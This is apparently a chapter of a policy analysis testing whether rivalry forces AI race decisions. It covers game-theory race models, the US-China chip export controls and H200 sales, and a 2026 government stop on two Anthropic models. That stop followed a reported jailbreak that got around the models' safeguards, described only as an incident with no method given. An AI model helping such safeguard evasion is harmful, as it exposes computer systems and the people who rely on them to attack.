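| Source of the 15% risk | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Holding back pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | never |
| A lone racer only | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
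| Whichever racer wins | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 63% |
| Each racer separately | 3 | 2.5 | −0.22 | −0.05 | 0% |

If only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, a country gains little safety by holding back alone, because the rival may cause it anyway. If each racing program is a separate danger, two of them carry a 28% risk, and holding back becomes slightly better whatever the rival does. The scores are invented, and small changes to them move the thresholds a lot. But the calculation shows that a risk of catastrophe doesn't automatically make restraint sensible, so a state can believe in the risk and still race.

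*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. But if American restraint made Chinese restraint likely enough to bring the 20% below 10%, the United States would hold back by the same reasoning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

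Roussel and colleagues developed a fuller model in which one state can be ahead of the other. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. As the potential harm from a catastrophe rises, they enter an assurance game, in which each will pause if it expects the other to, and eventually both pause whatever they expect of each other. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to examine the 15% figure closely, though not an objection to the mathematics.

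Officials can also make racing look unavoidable by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

Repeated play offers another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. The table in which racing is always the better choice describes a single round, but rivals who expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish racing. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), argues that Washington and Beijing are in this situation, since each can watch the other. That seems right for trade and most military competition. The argument would fail if one round could end the contest for good, so whether it holds for AI depends largely on whether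 a lead could be decisive.

### How much safety a race costs

Governments more often decide how much caution to give up for speed than whether to race at all, which is the choice a payoff table presents. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision about caution.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner scores 1 and every other team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster scores 0 for everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners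 on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

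With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the chance is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because teams that learn they are close have the most to gain from a little extra speed. In a later model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information is usually safer than private information, except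 when a small lead nearly settles the race. A government therefore can't tell from theory alone whether better intelligence about its rival would slow the race or speed it up.

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that cutting corners helps a team win and that the first success ends the contest, and these two assumptions produce the danger. Teams in the model also cannot stay out or propose a pause. The model shows how much a race might reduce safety, but not that states have to race. The reduction ranges from nothing to 80%, depending partly on enmity, which leaders can influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects.

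### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added time to the problem, so that states can choose to wait. (Dafoe also proposed the theory of military–economic selection in the previous section.) Two states are learning about a dangerous technology. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It can then wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the top level can deploy without risk. The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and both score −1 in a disaster. Since e is below 1, losing is always better than disaster.

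Stafford and colleagues found that a race between two states can be more dangerous when one is somewhat behind than when they are level. In a simplified illustration, whose figures are not from the paper, a laggard will almost certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 50% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 39% chance of losing anyway. Winning scores 0, disaster −1 and losing −e. If e is 0.9, waiting scores about −0.9 and deploying about −0.46, so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.1, waiting scores about −0.1 and deploying about −0.15, so it waits. A laggard so far behind that deploying could hardly bring success also waits. A laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance at less risk.

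They also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because states would start using a version they had considered too risky. The effect goes away once the technology is safe enough.

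In this model, too, whoever succeeds first wins for good. Stafford and colleagues say that a race without such an ending, or one that ends when the laggard gives up, would look quite different. The model also gives reason to doubt that a state's position forces its choice, because states with identical technology behave cautiously or recklessly depending on how much they hate to lose, and two leaders of the same state can differ in this.

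### Would a lead be decisive?

Those who expect a decisive lead usually assume that AI will speed up its own development. Once AI systems do most AI research, a short head start could become a huge lead in ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, as thinking it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader could then develop new weapons or disable a rival's ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider two levels of dominance. In the milder one, a state overpowers its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. In the stronger one, a "strategic monopoly", the state might find every mobile nuclear launcher and leave its rivals at its mercy.

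The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so cyberattacks could not easily disrupt them.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a lead would last. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Graylin reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once an estimated 12 to 14 months, had narrowed to two or three by the spring of 2026. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, concludes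 that neither country is likely to build a lead large enough for lasting dominance. But Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

These examples are weak evidence because they come from years in which people did most AI research, whereas Aschenbrenner was writing about what happens when AI does it. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of this shift may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. How much a lead matters would then depend heavily on the pattern of progress. If ability doubled every month, a state three months ahead would stay eight times as capable as its rival. If ability rose by a fixed amount every month, the same lead would soon be small relative to what both states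 could do. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to make progress closer to the second pattern. That is a reasonable guess, but officials deciding whether to race cannot know that it is right, and a modest chance of permanent defeat could frighten a reasonable government into racing.

### Finish lines and slow runners

The White House's July 2025 AI plan compares the AI race to the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that the space race ended when someone planted a flag on the Moon, while AI development has no such end point. States competing in military AI keep adding to their abilities, and Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could win permanently only by conquering its rival or crippling its research.

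Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum help narrow the disagreement by pointing out that a race needs a goal, which is why nobody talks about a race for the highest GDP. A decisive advantage would be such a goal. If no such advantage is available, a country that falls behind can catch up, so losing is much less frightening. In the assurance game above, raising the score for holding back alone from 1 to 1.75 lowers the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint, to justify holding back itself, from two thirds to one third.

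The premise that a state that slows down falls behind should be assessed separately for pauses in development and for safety rules, because they are very different ways of slowing down. According to Graylin, China regulates AI more heavily than most countries and reviews models before their public release, yet the gap between its models and America's narrowed. The gap might have narrowed faster without the rules, but China's progress is still hard to reconcile with the idea that any serious safety rule makes a country fall behind. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals, since each new model shows them what is possible. If so, a leader who slowed down would slow its rivals too, though probably by less. Much also depends on whether the rival is racing towards the same goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, and a later section examines the question.

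### What survived the change of party

The best evidence for structural competition is that American leaders kept talking about a race when the government changed hands. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", as Arbel and Tokson note. Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China by innovating faster. In 2024, with Biden still in office, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Some policy also continued. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how the new administration at first tightened the chip controls that the Biden administration had built up since 2022, although it later loosened some.

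Race language outlasted the Biden administration, which mildly supports the case for structural competition. This was a hoop test, meaning the case would have been badly weakened if the language had disappeared. The support is only mild because much else also survived the election. The same companies were lobbying, the same voters were worried about China, and many of the same experts were writing the reports. The two parties also used the shared language to defend opposite rules.

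Countries that are not superpowers provide a second piece of evidence. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, a few months before China published its plan, and dozens of governments followed. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, mention some of the resulting ambitions: Saudi Arabia wants to become the world's third-largest AI market, and leading players in France and Israel have promised to lead in specialized applications. These countries have very different leaders and political systems, so if nearly all of them made AI a national priority within a few years, a common outside pressure looks like a good explanation.

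But governments also copy each other. Ministers who see neighbors publishing AI strategies may want one too, for prestige or because consultants and international organizations recommend it, even if they don't feel threatened. Malta published a strategy in 2019, and its leaders seem very unlikely to have feared military defeat by a rival's AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives a reason to doubt that countries like Malta are competing in the superpowers' race, since a state with almost no chance of winning should stay out.

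Imitation and competition can overlap, because a frightened state may copy whatever seems to make others strong. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at what governments copy and which governments copy most. If fear drives the copying, the most threatened states should spend the most, and on expensive things such as chips, power plants and military systems. If fashion drives it, safe and threatened states should publish similar documents at about the same time, with modest budgets. The spread of plans alone fits both accounts, so it is good evidence that governments respond to each other but weak evidence that competition forces them to.

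### The missile gap

Even when a race is real, the fear behind it can be mistaken. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showing that its rockets could carry warheads to America. Within months, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the "missile gap".

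The missile gap favored the United States, which already had more launchers than the Soviet Union in September 1961. That month, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 after examining satellite photographs, and the true number was probably lower still.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the danger for everyone. The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, fits this description, but that doesn't show that the mistake forced the American buildup. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy's officials had other reasons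 for the buildup, including a sensible wish for weapons that could survive a surprise attack. If fear of a Soviet lead had forced the buildup, more accurate estimates would probably have slowed it.

The missile gap error also came from identifiable people and offices, including Khrushchev, the Air Force and the politicians who repeated the highest figures. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI could go wrong similarly, since neither government can measure its rival's AI abilities by satellite, and the companies that know most about those abilities want to sell products and oppose regulations. A mistaken estimate can also create the danger it describes. By October 1962 the Soviet Union was so far behind in intercontinental missiles that many historians think this was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba.

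## Selling advanced chips to China

Chip exports are the hardest case for the view that competition forces national AI decisions. Chinese AI companies have plenty of engineers and electricity but too few advanced chips, the processors that train and run large models. If rivalry decided policy, any American president would keep those chips out of China. From 2022 until the middle of 2025, American presidents did roughly that. Then Trump, who had promised to win the race, let Nvidia sell China a chip about six times as powerful as one he had blocked eight months earlier.

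### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China chips above a set performance level, or the machines needed to make them, and said it would normally refuse one. Earlier American controls had mostly applied to named companies, such as the telecoms and chip company Huawei, but the new ones covered the whole country.

Transformer, citing the magazine Wired, traces much of the work to a few people whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, and in the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and then worked for the National Security Commission on AI. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both became White House technology advisers.

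Their influence passes a hoop test, since the commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, well before the rule. But the recommendation was public, so others could have acted on it without them. Matheny left the White House in July 2022 to run the research organization RAND, and the rule came out three months later. This suggests that the rule no longer depended on him by the end, though it may have at the start.

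The 2022 rule restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made versions that exchanged data more slowly and sold them to China. When Biden's officials extended the rule to those versions in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones.

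### Three decisions in eight months

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have set up a tiered system of chip licences for the whole world, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The two decisions were broadly consistent, since Washington would be stricter with its rival and easier on everyone else.

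In July the administration reversed itself on the H20 and promised Nvidia licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue from the Chinese sales, and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

On 8 December Trump went much further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the detour made the charge a tax on imports. The Commerce Department's rule followed in January 2026, and Washington approved ten buyers,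 including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

### Licensed and smuggled chips

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's licensing office, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). But in the three months to 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these sales, but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports.

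Washington also closed a large gap that month. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres in other countries, which the rules on physical shipments did not cover. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H200s provide. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think smugglers use those countries.

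Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November and returned within two weeks, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He had long denied this, as NPR noted in *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and said the company could not easily tell who used its chips once computer makers and data centres had resold or rented them.

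Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that Megaspeed and a subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. If that is right, the total is about three times what Nvidia sold there under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

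The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). So when it relaxed the H200 rule, the department had reason to suspect that Chinese buyers were already getting restricted chips illegally. Supporters of strict controls will say that it should have tightened enforcement first, while supporters of sales can answer that China was getting the chips anyway and that legal sales at least bring in money. Either way, smuggling on this scale is good evidence that advanced chips are scarce in China, and the prediction that a racing state would not sell them depends on that scarcity.

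Huang also defended legal sales, telling Katie Britt, a Republican senator, that older generations of American chips should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### Deny or diffuse

The reversals reflect two theories of how to win. Under one, the United States wins by denying China computing power. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the very few companies that can make them are nearly all in the United States or allied countries. If those companies do not supply China, its developers will have to train smaller models or wait longer to train large ones. This matters most if an early lead in AI would last, as leading Biden officials feared.

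Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the same case in public. In a 2024 essay he described an alliance of countries that would build AI quickly, keep the key chips from its rivals, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democracies.

Sacks and Huang hold the other theory, that the US should make the world depend on American chips. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to another company's, so one sale makes the next more likely. On this view, refusing to sell in China hands the market to Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country". Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

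American companies could also spread their technology by selling to Europe or the Gulf states, so someone who believes in diffusion doesn't have to favor selling to China. The argument for selling to China also requires the claim that refusing to sell will make China's own chips better sooner.

A simple calculation shows what the claim involves. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of computing power this year. If America sells nothing, Chinese companies have to buy at home, and local output grows 60% a year. If America sells China 100 units every year, local chipmakers lose customers and their output grows only 40% a year. The new computing power China gets each year is then:

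| Year | America sells nothing | America sells 100 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 256 | 296 |
| 4 | 410 | 374 |
| 5 | 655 | 484 |

Compared with selling, denying China advanced chips gives it less new computing power for the first three years and more from the fourth. China's total chip purchases since the start do not become larger under denial until the sixth year. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive also disagree about chip sales. Someone who expects it within three or four years should deny China the chips, while someone who thinks it is decades away may reasonably sell them.

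The case for selling depends heavily on the gap between 60% and 40%. If Chinese output grew by 60% either way, American sales would add 100 units every year. Two facts suggest the gap is small. Beijing has limited purchases of the H200, so Chinese chipmakers keep many of their customers whatever Washington allows. The 2022 controls also cover chipmaking machines, so China cannot easily expand production even with willing buyers. The historian Chris Miller, whom Babic and Wong quote, argues that the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. However, the calculation leaves out the leverage that selling gives Washington, which can threaten to cut off a country that relies on American chips.

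### Who gains

Nvidia benefits from exports because it sells the chips, while Anthropic benefits from export controls because they weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American customers, including Anthropic. These interests don't prove that either company is insincere. Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI would lead him to want controls even if Anthropic gained nothing from them.

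Sacks's motives are harder to identify. According to Transformer, he has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which use AI chips far more than they sell them. Chinese demand for the same chips could raise their costs, so his investments do not obviously explain why he would want Nvidia to sell to China. Still, the trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls, perhaps because its members run data centres around the world and dislike licences. On the available evidence, the simplest explanation is that Sacks believes what he says.

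Neither the case for blocking H200 sales to China nor the case for allowing them explains the 25% charge. If the chip would help China catch up, the charge does not make the sale safe. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, Washington should want them to be cheap, and the charge makes Huawei's chips more attractive. The charge fits Trump's preference for being paid for concessions, and he had already bargained with Nvidia's Jensen Huang over the H20.

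### Changing the people

If Trump had won the 2020 election, his administration would probably have added more chip controls on China by October 2022, when Biden's did. In his first term, it had already cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and pressed the Netherlands not to let its most advanced chipmaking machines go to China. It is less clear that it would have restricted sales to the whole country based on a chip's performance, because that design came from people who thought computing power was the key to AI. The decision to tighten controls was therefore close to forced, but the form they took probably depended on a few advisers.

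The same test gives a very different answer for December 2025. Harris would almost certainly not have approved H200 sales, since the administration she served in as vice president had spent more than two years tightening the limits. Many Republicans would also have refused. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote the main export bill now before Congress. It would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal describes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

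Trump's own reversal is the best evidence. He blocked the H20 in April 2025 and approved the much stronger H200 in December. His cabinet did not agree on what he wanted. In November 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The H200 is the H100's successor, with more and faster memory. Bessent may have meant only unlicensed sales, but if not, he was describing a policy that Trump had dropped almost a year earlier.

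It is much harder to say whether anyone besides Trump was decisive. AsiaOne reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, but Sacks was also arguing for sales, and either man might have been enough without the other. We can infer little about Huang's influence from what happened after he resigned. Nvidia announced within a week that it had stopped shipping H200s, but Beijing was holding up imports and Washington had issued its new rule the day before.

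### Which predictions failed

The theory that competition forces national AI decisions correctly predicted the chip export controls of 2022, their tightening in 2023 and the H20 restriction of April 2025. Its predictions were wrong in July 2025 and more badly wrong in December.

If agencies simply repeated their routines, the licensing office, BIS, should have gone on refusing licences. It did keep its usual tools, and the H200 decision took the form of a change in how it reviews licence applications, but the push came from above. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. When BIS issued the rule on rented chips in November 2026, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS 2026), which is an unusual thing for an agency to say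 and does not suggest routine.

Three decisions in eight months fit bureaucratic bargaining better than any other explanation. That fit is weak evidence, though, because bargaining could equally well have produced three changes in the opposite direction.

If Nvidia had captured chip policy, export controls should have loosened steadily. The reversals of July and December 2025 fit that prediction, but the April restriction cost Nvidia billions, and Trump kept its best chips out of the deal and gave the government a quarter of the price of the rest. Nvidia therefore influenced the policy without controlling it. Whether that influence amounted to capture depends on whether the sales harmed the public, which supporters of denial and supporters of diffusion disagree about.

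### What a defender of competition can say

People who still think rivalry forced these decisions have three replies, the strongest of which concerns rare earths. These metals are used in magnets for products such as cars and missiles, and China processes most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them, and a magnet shortage soon forced Ford to stop work at a Chicago factory. A state in a race may have to trade something its rival wants for something it needs more urgently. On this account, selling the H20 chip was part of the race, and almost any president facing idle factories would have considered it.

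This explains July 2025 quite well, and Lutnick gave the same explanation at the time, but it explains December less well. By then Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had already agreed a truce on 30 October, under which China suspended its newest limits on rare earths. AsiaOne describes the H200 arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. But if Beijing had demanded H200s in exchange for its magnets, it is odd that it then kept most of them out. Fear of retaliation still seems to have lasted. When reporters asked Trump in November 2026 about delays in restricting Megaspeed, he suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

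Pressure from China also does not mean that Washington had no choice. Trump's April tariffs helped provoke China's rare-earth limits, so some of the pressure he faced in July came from his own decision.

The second reply is that selling was the best way to compete, because refusing to sell would have pushed China to build its own chips. That may be true, but then the same rivalry would explain a ban and a sale equally well.

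The last reply is that everyone involved agrees the rivalry matters. Huang told the Senate that America must win the AI race (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026), and the senators who attacked him agree. But Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

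Neither Biden nor Trump let Nvidia sell China its newest chips, which is more telling than this shared talk of winning. A White House spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that keeping the most advanced chips at home had always been the administration's policy. Competition probably forced that broad policy, or came close to forcing it, but it did not force the decision to sell the H200 at a 25% charge.

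Congress may now provide another test. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed tighter limits on chip sales for the first time, as Political Wire noted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach their three bills to the annual defense act. The bills are the kind of correction we would expect if rivalry pulls policy back into line over a few years, but while they would write the ban on Blackwell chips into law, they would keep Trump's policy of allowing H200 sales to China case by case.

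## Government routines and budgets

The president decided to allow H200 sales, and the licensing office followed. A president has time for only a few such decisions. Agencies make most of the others, usually by doing something close to what they did last year, so some policies that officials defend as answers to China may be little more than habit.

### Why agencies repeat themselves

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the political scientist Herbert Simon argued that officials cannot be perfectly rational because they think of very few of the possible actions, know only some of the consequences, and can only imagine how they will feel about them. They usually look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one, a method Simon later called "satisficing." People generally start by considering options close to what they already do, so they tend to choose one of those.

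Dividing work among departments narrows the search further. In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn asked 23 executives from one company to read a case about a steel firm and name the problem its new president should tackle first. Five of the six sales executives named sales, but only five of the other 17 did. By the same logic, an agency that licenses exports will tend to see a dangerous AI model as an export problem.

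Allison's organizational process model builds on this work. Governments split a problem among agencies, each agency handles its share by standing procedure, and leaders can choose only from the options those procedures produce. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had a contingency plan for a much wider attack and offered them a version of it with about 500 sorties. The advisers concluded that a small strike was impossible, which made the blockade look better.

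Bendor and Hammond objected that simple routines can combine to produce complicated and even clever behavior, so a rigid policy is not a reliable sign of routine. A mismatch between tool and problem is a better sign, because it suggests that an agency built the tool for something else. But a leader in a hurry may also use an ill-suited law because it is already available, so it matters who started the process as well as which tool they used. In budgets, the sign of routine is small yearly changes, since officials start from last year's figure.

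### The stop on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government stopped two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected users because it was so good at hacking. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with more safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

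Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then told the government about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review of new models, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off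 both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the real concern to be the jailbreak, which it said had turned up only a few minor software flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

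Over the next two weeks Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic offered to let the government test new frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

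### An export rule for a safety problem

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which his department's licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers. Under the act, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter without consulting the public first. The letter privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously sell without one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Before this, no one had used one to cut off access to an AI model.

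It fitted the problem badly. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a list of countries, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

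The largest mismatch concerns safety. If a jailbreak lets people use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, an American criminal can use it as easily as a foreign one. But the letter did not forbid Americans from using the models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality.

Other laws would have fitted no better. The Treasury's sanctions powers cannot restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and an existing order on technology supply chains was written for imports. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled goods, but Trump's Commerce Department had since dropped the rule. It would have been of limited use anyway because, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers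 use a model. A control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff.

This supports Garekar's explanation that the government turned to export law because it had no AI safety law. With a law against unsafe releases, the government could have ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone and given its reasons. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have that power, under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

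### Who reached for the tool

The use of an existing law is weak evidence of who was responsible for the stop, because officials who want to act at once must use the laws they have. If the stop came from the licensing office's routine, we would expect the office to have noticed the problem, assessed it and followed its normal steps.

It seems to have done none of these. Kessler, the head of the office, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. He added that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing the models. Four members of Congress from both parties suspected that the department had skipped steps required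 by law. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling a new technology and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process.

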